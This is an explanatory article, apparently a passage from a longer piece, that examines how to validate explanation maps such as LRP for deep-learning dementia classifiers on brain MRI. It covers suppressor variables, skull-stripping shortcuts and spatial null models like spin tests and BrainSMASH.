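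Features like these, which carry no information about the label but help a network interpret the features that do, are called suppressor variables. A faithful map might therefore highlight the ventricles. Blanking out the hippocampus cannot reveal suppressor variables, because the correction has removed any information about the label that the rest of the brain carries on its own, so the prediction fails whether or not the network uses them.

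The researchers reply that maps for medical use should prioritize regions directly related to the label. This is a reasonable view of what doctors need, but it doesn't show that LRP misdescribed the network. The reverse test, blanking out everything except the hippocampus, would show how much the network relied on the rest of the brain.

Suppressor variables are unlikely to explain all of the false positives. In the same network, changing only the LRP rule for the first layer lowered the false positive rate for the hippocampus from 68% to 41%, so the difference came from the explanation method.

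### Why might LRP follow the ventricles?

The preprint offers three possible mechanisms. In the first, rules that distribute positive and negative contributions separately may pull relevance towards sharp borders between tissue and fluid. The ventricles and the brain stem have the most prominent borders of this kind.

The same rules also give less weight, or none, to evidence that lowers the output. In the two-voxel network, for example, the version with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gave none of neuron B's relevance to the voxel that had lowered B's activation. If a network recognises a small hippocampus mainly through contributions that lower its output, the hippocampus may get little relevance, and other regions then get more because the total relevance is fixed.

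The third mechanism is brightness. Researchers usually standardise the brightness of scans before training, which gives very dark or very bright areas extreme values. These values may magnify relevance in the same structures. The preprint recommends changing one factor at a time to separate the three mechanisms, but nobody has yet done this.

Gradient times input, which amounts to the basic LRP rule, performed well on the brain tasks, so the researchers do not reject LRP in principle. They blame the combinations of rules that others had tuned on photographs, and call standard LRP provisional until someone develops rules for brain scans. The University of Tübingen plans further benchmarks with the same kind of label in its project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, which runs from 2026 to the end of 2028.

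### How close were the dementia study's rules?

The dementia study's combination of rules was very similar to two of the four combinations that failed, the ones with the flat rule near the scan. The flat rule seems to have been a good choice, since it lowered the false positive rate, averaged over the eight labels in the table, from 54% to 36% with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and from 56% to 42% with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. But the two combinations with the flat rule still had false positives for the hippocampus in 41% and 44% of cases.

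These rates do not apply directly to the study by Leonardsen and colleagues. Their network was smaller than the one in the preprint and lacked its skip connections, and they applied the flat rule to two layers instead of one. They also averaged the maps of 697 patients. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but the ventricles are in much the same place in everyone, so an error at their borders would remain in the average.

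The regions that stood out in the dementia maps are also inconclusive. The nucleus accumbens and the amygdala both lie close to the ventricles, as one would expect if LRP had followed the borders. But the hippocampus, which also borders a ventricle, was not among the top regions.

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of the field, notes that studies have used many different LRP rules with little obvious justification. It also views the method more favourably, citing work in which the version with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gave clinically valuable maps for Alzheimer's disease. In the preprint, that version was among those that produced many false positives. The two findings are compatible because relevance at the ventricles looks sensible in Alzheimer's disease, and only a task with a known answer would show that it was an error.

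### What an unrelated classifier catches and what it misses

A border pattern can explain the dementia map's lead over the sex map only if it differs between the two maps. A sex classifier may produce more or less of the pattern than a dementia classifier does. In the preprint, one version of LRP had false positives in 8% of cases when the network predicted the area of the gyrus rectus and in 86% when it predicted the thickness of the short insular gyrus, although the network design was the same and the people were almost the same. Differences in accuracy do not explain this well. The network predicted the area of the gyrus rectus less accurately than the volume of the caudate (R² of 0.41 versus 0.88), yet LRP made fewer errors for the gyrus rectus.

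A classifier trained on an unrelated label also cannot show that an explanation method can find a signal. An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, illustrates this problem with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, and trained networks to tell the animals apart. They trained other networks on photographs in which half the cats and half the dogs had the watermark, so it did not help distinguish them.

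The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on new photographs with the same mix but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group had an AUC of 0.89 on both. The second group resembles a classifier trained on an unrelated label, because its training photographs contained the same watermark but the watermark did not help distinguish cats from dogs.

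Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods, including two versions of LRP. In both groups of networks, the watermark's area received about twice the average relevance when the photograph had the watermark. Without the watermark, the same area received about the average. In the comparison between the two groups, the watermark's presence accounted for 61 to 70% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method, and the way the network was trained accounted for 2 or 3%.

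The control was partly useful here. Someone who saw a bright watermark in a map from the first group might have concluded that the classifier used a shortcut, and the second group's maps would have shown that the brightness wasn't proof. But the shortcut was real, and the maps barely showed it. The first group's scores were slightly higher on average, a difference that was statistically clear across thousands of images but would be hard to notice in any single map.

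This happened partly because the maps followed the image itself. Clark and colleagues retrained the networks with brightness coded in reverse, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The photographs contained the same information, but LRP with the basic rule and a small constant now gave the watermark less relevance than the same area without it. LRP with separate treatment of positive and negative contributions still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that this version responds to edges. That fits the first mechanism proposed for brain scans. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because Stefan Haufe is an author of both. A watermark on a photograph is also a much sharper feature than shrinkage in a brain.

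If a dementia classifier's explanation map performs no better than a sex classifier's, the dementia model may have learned nothing specific to the disease, or the explanation method may be unable to show what the model learned. The first possibility becomes more likely if the same method highlights the hippocampus when applied to a network trained to predict corrected hippocampal volume. If the method cannot do this, the comparison provides little evidence about the dementia model.

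### How much does a small difference between methods mean?

The dementia study adopted its comparison with a meta-analysis from Wang and colleagues, who also ran a positive control. They made 10,000 images from the scans of 250 healthy people, brightened the hippocampus by a random amount in half of the images, and added noise to all of them. The networks learned to recognise the brightened images with 90% accuracy.

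They compared LRP with two other methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over copies of the scan that range from black to full brightness, then multiplies the result by the scan. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a map from guided backpropagation. The table gives each map's Dice overlap with the hippocampus in the artificial task and with the meta-analysis in the real one. The linear model is their baseline, a support vector machine whose weights serve as the map.

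| Source of the map | Overlap with the brightened hippocampus | Overlap with the meta-analysis | Blur used for the meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.550 | 4 mm |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.763 | 0.540 | 8 mm |
| LRP | 0.766 | 0.502 | 7 mm |
| Linear model | 0.744 | 0.479 | 12 mm |

All of the maps highlighted the brightened hippocampus reasonably well, so LRP passed this positive control. But the test was easier than the later one, because the researchers inserted a change in brightness, whereas dementia changes the shape and size of structures. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* avoided inserted signals because they turn the task into detecting an artificial pattern.

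With the real scans, LRP beat the linear model by only 0.023 and integrated gradients beat it by 0.071. These figures use the greatest overlap that Wang and colleagues found for each map after trying 850 combinations of 17 amounts of blur, including none, and 50 cut-offs. They had a good reason to blur the maps, because the meta-analysis blurs its coordinates too. But trying 850 combinations would also raise the best overlap for a map with no disease information.

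Blurring could also help such a map because the scans contained only grey matter, after the researchers removed the white matter and the ventricles. If a map gives all grey matter the same score, blurring it produces the highest values where grey matter is thickest. The hippocampus and the amygdala are compact lumps of grey matter, so they would tend to stand out even if the map contained nothing about dementia. This may have helped the linear model's map, which covered most of the grey matter before blurring and whose overlap rose by more than 0.3 after it.

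How researchers turn a model into a map can matter as much as the choice of model. *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, a later conference abstract by Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), repeats the three network results but reports an overlap of only 0.363 for the linear model. Its map of the linear model shows "activation patterns", which usually means weights adjusted for the correlations between voxels. The two linear-model scores differ by 0.116, more than the 0.071 difference between integrated gradients and the linear model's weights.

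Running a sex classifier through the same 850 combinations would provide a baseline for these numbers. If its best overlap were 0.20, all four maps would contain a good deal of information related to the diagnosis, and the differences between them would be minor. If it were 0.48, the LRP map would be only 0.02 better than a map from a network trained without any diagnoses. The gap between LRP and the linear model would be 0.023 in both cases.

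### Can agreement between methods replace a control?

Martin and colleagues looked for agreement among eleven explanation methods, which they applied to a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Most of their analysis used single slices from the middle of the brain. They argue that if the maps change with the method but not with the network, the methods are probably measuring different things.

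They measured agreement as the Dice overlap between the top 10% of pixels in the two networks' average maps. On coronal slices, which divide the front of the head from the back and show the hippocampus well, the overlap reached 0.64 for maps based on the plain gradient and 0.67 for LIME, which hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. Both values are well above chance, since two unrelated selections of 10% would overlap by about 0.10, or by 0.25 if both had to lie inside a brain that filled 40% of the slice. On sagittal slices, which divide left from right, there was little or no agreement.

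LIME's high score may partly reflect how it works. It usually divides the image into segments and gives each segment a single score. If both networks rely on the same segment, even for slightly different reasons, the maps agree on every pixel in it.

Agreement on a coronal slice makes it less likely that the highlighted region is specific to one network, but it doesn't rule out a cause that both networks share, such as age. Patients in the training data were on average five years older than healthy participants, so two good networks could both use signs of age, and all eleven methods could correctly highlight those signs. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their maps may reflect such differences, and add that the same regions would probably appear in a matched group because they are also associated with dementia.

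Different explanation methods can also produce the same error, and their similar maps would then look like strong confirmation. In the preprint on UK Biobank scans, all four versions of LRP highlighted unrelated regions in at least 86% of cases for the short insular gyrus.

Less closely related methods can give opposite results. The same researchers trained a network to estimate age and compared its maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and similar people without it. The ventricles contributed more to the age estimates of people with the disease in maps from LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, but less in maps from SmoothGrad, gradient times input and DeepLift.

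The researchers consider these results mutually exclusive. That may be too strong, because a gradient method can miss ventricles whose effect on the estimated age is already saturated. But saturation does not fully explain the disagreement, because DeepLift compares the scan with an average brain instead of measuring the effect of a small change, and its result agreed with SmoothGrad's.

The six methods were evenly split. If the researchers had tested only LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, all the results would have agreed, even though LRP and Grad-CAM were the two methods that did badly when the answer was known.

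## Can a map beat the control and still mislead?

Suppose the explanation method works perfectly and the dementia map matches the known disease regions far better than the sex map does. The dementia classifier has then learned something that helps predict the diagnosis but not sex. That could be the disease or anything else that differed between the patients and the healthy people in the dataset.

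### Which shortcuts can the control catch?

A sex classifier can expose a shortcut only if it also relies on that shortcut, so the result of the comparison depends on which labels the shortcut predicts.

| The feature predicts | Example | Where it appears | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and sex | A trace of a hospital that scanned mostly male patients | Both maps | The dementia map's lead shrinks, which is a warning |
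| Diagnosis only | A trace of a hospital that scanned mostly patients, half of them women | Dementia map | The shortcut looks like a disease feature |
| Sex only | Head size | Sex map | The control becomes easier or harder to beat |
| Neither | A bright rim that the explanation method adds at every edge | Both maps | The effect mostly cancels out |

The control requires matching by sex, but matching also makes the control less sensitive to shortcuts. If most patients in an unmatched dataset are men, any shortcut to the diagnosis also helps predict sex, and the sex classifier may learn it. Matching removes this correlation between the shortcut and sex.

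The shortcut's location also affects the dementia map's score. A trace at the top of the head would lower the score by drawing relevance away from the known disease regions, but the same trace in the temporal lobe would raise the score, and the dementia map would beat the control because of the shortcut.

In the North American ADNI study, a network that recognised a site's scanner could use it to guess the diagnosis. The supplement to the preprint *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,269 ADNI scans by site, before any matching. About a third are scans of patients, but one site contributed 40 scans of patients and none of healthy people, and another contributed 76 of healthy people and none of patients.

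Leonardsen and colleagues matched patients and controls by site, which should remove most such shortcuts. But ADNI used so many scanners that they matched its participants by the scanner's field strength instead. All 3,269 scans in the list came from 3-tesla machines, so matching by field strength would treat them as one site. The two studies selected their participants differently, and the imbalance in the dementia study may have been smaller.

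### Skull-stripping and the edge of the brain

Before training, many researchers run software that deletes the skull, the scalp and other tissue around the brain from their scans. This step, called skull-stripping, leaves a sharp new border between the brain and empty space. Leonardsen and colleagues also skull-stripped their scans.

To test whether networks use this border, Tinauer and colleagues took 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex. They warped all the scans to a template and made a second, skull-stripped copy of each. They then converted both copies to binary masks, with every voxel black or white, using thresholds of 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. These masks keep shapes but lose the contrast between grey and white matter.

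They trained the same small network up to 30 times on each of the eight kinds of image, using ten data splits and three sets of starting weights. They made maps using LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and compared them with the maps from the network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans.

| Image | Accuracy, with skull | Accuracy, stripped | Map correlation, with skull | Map correlation, stripped |
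|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scan | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.13 | 1 (comparison map) |
| Mask at 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Mask at 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Mask at 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

After skull-stripping, discarding all the contrast within the tissue lowered performance by at most 3.5 percentage points. The relevance lay mainly at the tissue boundary. The mask with the lowest threshold, which keeps the most tissue, gave the map with the highest correlation. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on volume and on brain contours that skull-stripping had introduced, and they call this a shortcut.

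The accuracies show that shape is enough for this level of performance, but the maps are weaker evidence that the ordinary network relied on the same shapes. With these LRP settings, a voxel with zero brightness gets zero relevance, so all the maps from stripped scans are empty outside the brain. This shared outline raises the correlation between them, as it did with the reference map in the dementia study. The voxels that held the top 10% of the relevance overlapped much less. Of the voxels in either selection, only 15 to 17% were in both, though this was far above the 1% or less for scans with the skull.

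It is also debatable whether the edge of the brain is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and warping to a template does not fully remove the effect, so part of what the network uses from the contour may be real tissue loss. The 78.0% accuracy at the highest threshold with the skull still in place also suggests this, because that threshold makes the ventricles and the hippocampus stand out.

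The best evidence of a problem comes from a test in which Tinauer and colleagues applied the trained networks to scans of other people, taken from two Austrian studies and processed in the same way. The score of the network for ordinary stripped scans fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, while that of the network for ordinary scans with the skull stayed about the same (71.1% and 72.3%), so the advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared. The scores of networks trained on stripped masks at the two lower thresholds fell to 58.5% and 52.2%, close to guessing.

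The Austrian and ADNI scans had similar numbers of brain voxels before skull-stripping but systematically different numbers afterward. A network that had learned from ADNI how small a patient's brain usually is would therefore apply the wrong cut-off to the Austrian scans. This could happen even if brain size is a good sign of the disease, so the result shows that the skull-stripping software distorts the measurement, but it doesn't show that brain size is unrelated to dementia.

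Accuracy on a single dataset would not have revealed this. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports that skull-stripping raised the accuracy of its MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0% and attributes the gain to removing irrelevant features.

### Would a sex classifier have revealed it?

Tinauer and colleagues did not train a sex classifier, so we can only infer what its map would show. Any network can easily detect a sharp border, and in rigidly aligned scans the border's position also indicates head size, so a sex classifier would probably highlight it. Researchers would then know that a bright edge in the dementia map is not specific to dementia, and they would have a baseline for correlations such as 0.58.

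But the software may also cut differently in patients. An earlier paper from the same research group cites evidence that skull-stripping can be biased by which patient group a scan comes from. For example, if the software leaves a slightly thicker rim on shrunken brains, the rim predicts diagnosis but not sex. The dementia map would then be brighter at the rim than the sex map, and a reader comparing them would attribute the difference to the disease. If both maps highlight the edge, the sex map because of head size and the dementia map because of the rim, the similarity might lead the reader to distrust the dementia map, but for the wrong reason.

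Processing the maps can hide the problem further. Leonardsen and colleagues deleted all relevance outside the brain, which makes sense for a map of brain disease but also removes part of the evidence that a network is using the border.

That earlier paper had tried to solve the problem during training. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, used 264 scans of 128 patients and 378 scans of 290 healthy people. Networks that received the whole head relied mostly on the scalp and skull. With stripped scans, the relevance moved to the new edge of the brain. The researchers then rewarded the network during training for placing relevance inside the brain:

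$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \sum_{i \in M} R_i$$

Here $M$ is the set of voxels inside the brain and $R_i$ is the relevance of voxel $i$. Since the total relevance is fixed, increasing it inside the brain reduces it outside. The guided networks highlighted tissue beside the ventricles. With linearly aligned scans, their balanced accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 79.5% for stripped scans and 74.3% for whole heads.

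Such a network was trained to place relevance inside the brain, so finding it there is no longer evidence about the network. The concentration beside the ventricles is more interesting, because the mask covered the whole brain and did not favour that area. But the tests with known answers suggested that LRP may produce false positives there. A simple regression on three volumes (the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles) reached 82.0%, so the networks may have learned little more than how much tissue was missing.

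The same group later repeated the comparison on brain images sensitive to iron, in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025). A network with stripped images and a guided network had almost the same accuracy, 77.0% and 75.9%. When the researchers grouped the maps by similarity, only the guided network's maps formed groups that corresponded to patients and healthy people, and only after the maps had been warped to a template.

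### A region can matter without being diseased

Even without a shortcut, a faithful map may highlight a region that the disease does not affect, because a suppressor variable in that region can help the network use information from other regions.

Suppose that region A measures shrinkage plus an unwanted scanner effect, and region B measures only the scanner effect. The numbers are invented.

| Person | Shrinkage | Scanner effect | Region A | Region B | A − B |
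|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, scanner 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Healthy, scanner 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patient, scanner 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Patient, scanner 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Region B averages 2.5 in both groups, so it is useless for diagnosis by itself. Region A alone is not enough either, because a healthy person on scanner 2 has a higher value than a patient on scanner 1. Subtracting B from A separates all four people correctly. The best linear classifier therefore gives the regions weights of 1 and −1, which are equal in size. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this construction to warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of brain function.

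For the patient on scanner 2, basic LRP assigns 6 to region A and −4 to region B. Leonardsen and colleagues set negative relevance to zero, which here would remove B, the misleading region. But suppose the scanner effect lowers A instead of raising it. Measured relative to an average reading, A is now 2 − 4 = −2, B is still 4, and the best classifier adds them to get the same score of 2. LRP assigns −2 to A and 4 to B. With negative values set to zero, the map highlights only B, the region the disease does not affect.

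A masking test would not correct the mistake. Covering region B would set its value to zero and change the score from 2 to −2, correctly showing that the classifier depends on B.

A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel correlates with the label at 0.83 and the other at 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the label at 0.92.

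Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested explanation methods on such cases. They made 8 × 8 pixel images with a signal in the upper and lower left corners and a disturbance, unrelated to the label, in the upper left and upper right. The classifiers were almost perfect when the signal was strong. LRP nevertheless gave the upper right corner about as much relevance as the upper left, and more than the lower left, where the signal was undisturbed. Keeping only the highest scores would not help much with such a map. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves, for a problem with two features, that several methods also give relevance to a feature unrelated to the label.

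For a linear classifier, there is a remedy. Haufe and colleagues replace each weight by the covariance between that region and the classifier's output:

$$a = \Sigma_x w$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $\Sigma_x$ the covariances between regions. In the table above, this gives 1 for region A and 0 for region B. Methods based on this idea did best in the tests by Wilming and colleagues. The correction comes from linear models, though, and a deep network for brain scans is not linear.

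Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label. That standard works for finding the disease, but a map that left out region B would describe the network incorrectly.

Sex can act as a suppressor, as in the invented hippocampal volumes, where separate cut-offs for men and women improved accuracy. Wilming and colleagues warn that a doctor who sees a classifier use sex this way may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. A sex classifier would highlight the same features, so using one as a control can help readers spot this problem. It would not help them spot a suppressor that cancels a scanner effect unrelated to sex.

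### From the average patient to one patient

The dementia map's correlation of 0.64 with the reference map is for an average over 697 patients, but a doctor would see one patient's map. The average can be excellent even when individual maps are poor. Suppose that each patient's map is the sum of a common pattern and individual noise with nine times the variance. A single map then correlates with the common pattern at $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, while the average of 697 maps correlates with it at 0.99.

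Averaging maps across patients can also dilute the sign of a shortcut that affects only some of them. When Tinauer and colleagues grouped the individual maps of the network trained on masks at 41.25% with the skull in place, one group showed relevance in the skull. If only one patient in ten showed relevance there, the average map would show it at a tenth of its strength.

Leonardsen and colleagues offer evidence that the differences between individual maps have some meaning. In 733 people with mild cognitive impairment, they compared the 64 summary numbers from each map with 17 measures of cognition and daily functioning, and found 48 significant correlations after correcting for age, sex and the classifier's prediction. As with the forecasts of dementia, they did not check whether a sex classifier's maps would show similar correlations.

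Individual maps are least helpful when the classifier is wrong. The dementia classifier missed 157 of the 854 patients, and their maps were visually indistinguishable from those of correctly classified healthy people. LRP divides up the classifier's score, so a low score leaves little positive relevance to display. A nearly empty map therefore reflects the classifier's low score and gives a doctor no independent evidence that the person is healthy.

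The opposite error is just as hard to see. The reported accuracy implies that the classifier also labelled about 100 healthy people as having dementia. Their scores were positive, so their maps must contain positive relevance. In the study by Tinauer and colleagues, the maps for one group of healthy people misclassified as patients emphasised the ventricles, which would look like reasonable evidence of disease.

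The average maps exclude all of these people. Even for the patients included, Leonardsen and colleagues caution that a map may not show all the evidence of dementia in the scan. If shrinkage in one region is enough for a high score, the network may ignore shrinkage elsewhere, so a region that is dark on the map is not necessarily healthy.

### Why was the hippocampus missing?

Leonardsen and colleagues thought the hippocampus was missing from the map mainly because the network's large filters can spread relevance beyond a structure and because the network probably responds to the gaps around shrunken tissue.

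This is plausible, since fluid fills the space that lost tissue leaves behind. But the study did not test it, and the same reasoning casts doubt on the regions that did stand out. The amygdala lies directly in front of the hippocampus, and the parahippocampal gyrus lies beneath it. If relevance can move from a structure to its surroundings, some of the relevance in these two regions may belong to the hippocampus. It would be inconsistent to use this explanation for the dark hippocampus and still count the two bright regions as confirmation.

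The sex classifier cannot show whether the relevance in the other map is displaced, because its own map comes from the same kind of filters and the same LRP rules. Its relevance may be displaced too, but around the structures it uses to recognise sex.

The absence of the hippocampus also had little negative effect on the comparison with the reference map, because it was not among the top three regions there either. Both rankings use the average value within a region, so a long structure that is strongly affected at one end can rank below a small structure that lies entirely within an affected area.

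### What agreement with known regions rewards

A reference map built from published studies of tissue loss favours models that find what those studies found. If a disease affects 300 voxels and earlier studies have identified 200 of them, a map that marks only those 200 has a Dice overlap of 1 with the reference map. A map that correctly marks all 300 has an overlap of 2 × 200 / (300 + 200) = 0.80, so its lead over the sex map is 0.20 smaller even though it is more accurate.

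The reference map also covers only one kind of change, because the studies behind it compared amounts of tissue. They could miss iron deposits or damage to white matter that leaves its volume unchanged. A network's score would therefore fall if it detected such changes and rise if it used a shortcut that happened to lie in the temporal lobe.

The dementia map and the published coordinates could share some errors, because studies of tissue loss often skull-strip and warp their scans too. If the software processes shrunken brains differently, it may shift the coordinates in the same direction as the map, and their agreement would then be partly due to the software.

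Leonardsen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to check a map against existing knowledge while leaving room for discoveries. They add that current datasets are not labelled in enough detail to show whether the small features of an individual map are meaningful or noise. In the guided networks of Tinauer and colleagues, for example, the relevance beside the ventricles could come from enlarged ventricles, white matter damage, iron or the explanation method. A reference map of grey matter loss would mark most of this relevance as wrong, whatever its cause. Tinauer and colleagues suggest using MRI measurements of tissue composition, such as iron content, to separate these possibilities.

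## How can the control be made stronger?

The dementia map's correlation with the reference map is 0.23 higher than the sex map's, but this comparison uses only one sex classifier. Another network or label might have given a different gap, so it is hard to say whether 0.23 is unusual.

The control is stronger with 19 comparison maps than with one, each from a network trained on another real label. If the dementia map is no better than these maps, it will still score higher than a single one half of the time. It will score higher than all 19 only one time in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 19 scores form a null distribution, the range of scores to expect from maps with no special connection to the disease.

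Training more networks would take little computing time. Each dementia network took Leonardsen and colleagues about four hours to train on one graphics processor, so 19 more would take just over three days. At that rate, their search for good settings, which tried 24 combinations for each of five splits, would have taken about 20 days.

### Labels, training runs and people

Training 19 sex classifiers measures how much the scores vary between training runs, but measuring how much they vary between labels requires classifiers trained on different labels. If sex features happen to lie near the disease regions, all the sex maps will score too high, and averaging them will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

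| Source of variation | How to measure it | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Train classifiers for several unrelated labels | Any feature that all the labels share with the disease |
| Training run | Train again with a new order of scans and new random choices | How a different label would score |
| People in training | Train on different splits of the dataset | How the networks would behave at other hospitals |
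| People in the average map | Redraw the patients and average their maps again | How new networks would differ from the existing ones |

Let control scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_L$ between labels and $\sigma_R$ between training runs for the same label. With $K$ labels and $R$ runs for each, the variance of the average control score is

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{KR}$$

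If the standard deviation were 0.08 between labels and 0.04 between training runs (invented values), a control based on a single sex classifier would have a standard error of 0.089. Training the sex classifier 20 times would reduce this only to 0.080. Training four classifiers on each of five unrelated labels would also take 20 networks, but would reduce the standard error to 0.037.

Good control labels are scarce. With five of them, a dementia map that does no better than the controls still has a one in six chance of scoring highest. Researchers should therefore publish the score for each label as well as the average. The corrected brain measurements that served as positive controls could supply dozens more labels, each with its signal in a known place outside the disease regions. But a network that needs only one small structure to predict its label has little need for general features,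 so the dementia map would beat these controls more easily.

Repeated training is already normal in research on sex differences. In *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth*, Keller, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise sex from the layout of brain networks in 6,437 children aged nine and ten. They repeated the analysis with 100 random splits of the data and averaged the resulting weights. They also trained 1,000 models on shuffled labels to estimate the accuracy expected by chance. They used support vector machines, which train much faster than deep networks.

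They also mapped sex differences point by point, without a classifier. The maps from two halves of the study correlated at 0.90, but the correlation with a map from an earlier study, which used other scanners and covered a wider range of ages, was only 0.59. A map of sex differences can evidently change substantially between datasets, so researchers should train the control on their own scans rather than borrow a published sex map.

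A researcher can resample the patients in the average map without training another classifier. Each round draws 697 patients at random from the original 697, allowing repeats, averages their dementia maps and their sex maps, and calculates the lead. Using the same patients for both maps keeps the anatomy equal. After several hundred rounds, the middle 95% of the leads forms an interval. With so many patients the interval would probably be narrow, but it would not measure how the lead would change with another sex classifier or another label.

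### Why smooth maps match by chance

Neighbouring voxels in an explanation map usually have similar scores, a property called spatial autocorrelation. This is because the anatomy is smooth, the flat LRP rule blurs the relevance, and averaging over patients blurs it further. The reference map is smooth too, because the meta-analysis turns every published coordinate into a blurred ball. If one large bright patch happens to fall on a disease region, a single coincidence makes thousands of voxels match the reference map.

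For two unrelated maps with $N$ independent voxels, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the brain fills a quarter of the image, it has about 1.4 million voxels. If these were all independent, the standard deviation would be below 0.001, and even a correlation of 0.01 would look highly significant. But smoothness reduces the number of effectively independent voxels. The dementia study does not report how smooth its maps were, so suppose, purely for illustration, that they contain only as much information as 100 independent voxels. The standard deviation would then be 0.10, and correlations between −0.20 and 0.20 would be unremarkable. If the dementia and sex maps each varied independently by this much, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.14, and a lead of 0.23 would be suggestive at best.

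Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, generated random maps with the same smoothness as a real map of the brain's surface, which had almost 30,000 points. An ordinary significance test, which treated the points as independent, gave a significant correlation in 91% of pairs instead of the expected 5%.

The same thing happened with real data. The main pattern of gene activity across 180 brain regions correlated at −0.43 with distance from the primary visual cortex, with a p-value of about two in a billion. When Burt and colleagues allowed for smoothness, the p-value rose to 0.25. But a difference between sensory and association areas in a measure related to myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, remained significant at 0.01.

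### Spin tests and surrogate maps

The remedy is to compare the real correlation with correlations from maps that are equally smooth but have their patches in random places. Alexander-Bloch and colleagues introduced the most popular version, the spin test, in 2018. It inflates the folded surface of the brain into a sphere, rotates the map by a random angle and projects it back. After perhaps 1,000 rotations, the researcher counts how often a rotated map correlates as strongly as the original.

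Inflating the brain's folded surface into a sphere stretches some distances and shrinks others. In *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) found that the spin test had the intended false positive rate of 5% for maps generated on a sphere. For maps generated on the folded surface, the rate rose as the maps became smoother. Discarding the most distorted 77.5% of rotations brought it back to about 5%, but the remaining rotated maps can resemble the original too closely, which increases the risk of missing a real match.

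The spin test also works only on the surface of the brain. It cannot handle the nucleus accumbens or the amygdala, two of the three regions that stood out in the dementia map. Burt and colleagues' method can, because it generates new maps, called surrogates, for any set of points with known distances between them. Their software, BrainSMASH, measures smoothness with a variogram:

$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } (x_i - x_j)^2$$

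where the average covers all pairs of points about a distance $h$ apart. In a smooth map, $\gamma$ is small for close pairs and grows with distance, and in a shuffled map it is flat. The software shuffles the values of the real map, then replaces each one with a weighted average of its nearest neighbours. It tries several numbers of neighbours, keeps the one whose variogram fits the original best, and finally rescales the map and adds a little noise.

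Surrogate maps can still produce too many false positives. In *Comparing spatial null models for brain maps* (2021), Markello and Misic tested several methods on pairs of simulated maps with a chosen smoothness and correlation, built as described in *Simulated data analyses*, part of the study's documentation. All the methods that preserved smoothness gave more realistic results than simple shuffling, but they still found too many matches. For detailed three-dimensional maps like those in the dementia study, *Recommendations for spatial nulls*, from the same documentation, names Burt and colleagues' method as the only realistic option.

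A later test makes that a little worrying. In *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 pairs of unrelated surface maps at each of seven levels of smoothness. The spin test's false positive rate rose from 5.7% to 12.3% as the maps became smoother, and BrainSMASH's reached 36.3%. The rate for their method, eigenstrapping, stayed between 2.1% and 5.6%. Eigenstrapping splits a map into wave patterns of different lengths, randomly rotates the waves within each group of similar length, and adds them up again. They set the number of waves with a rule based on the smoothness of the simulated maps, which may have helped. With very smooth maps, eigenstrapping often missed real but weak correlations.

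In *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* (2026), Wang, Peng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the spin test and BrainSMASH are too strict. In their simulations with realistic brain maps, both tests missed correlations that resampling the participants detected. The disagreement comes from what counts as a real match. They treat any nonzero correlation between the population-average maps as real, even if the maps correlate only because both are smooth. They created some of these correlations by rotating one map until it matched another by the desired amount. A spin test treats such a match as chance, so it is expected to miss many of them.

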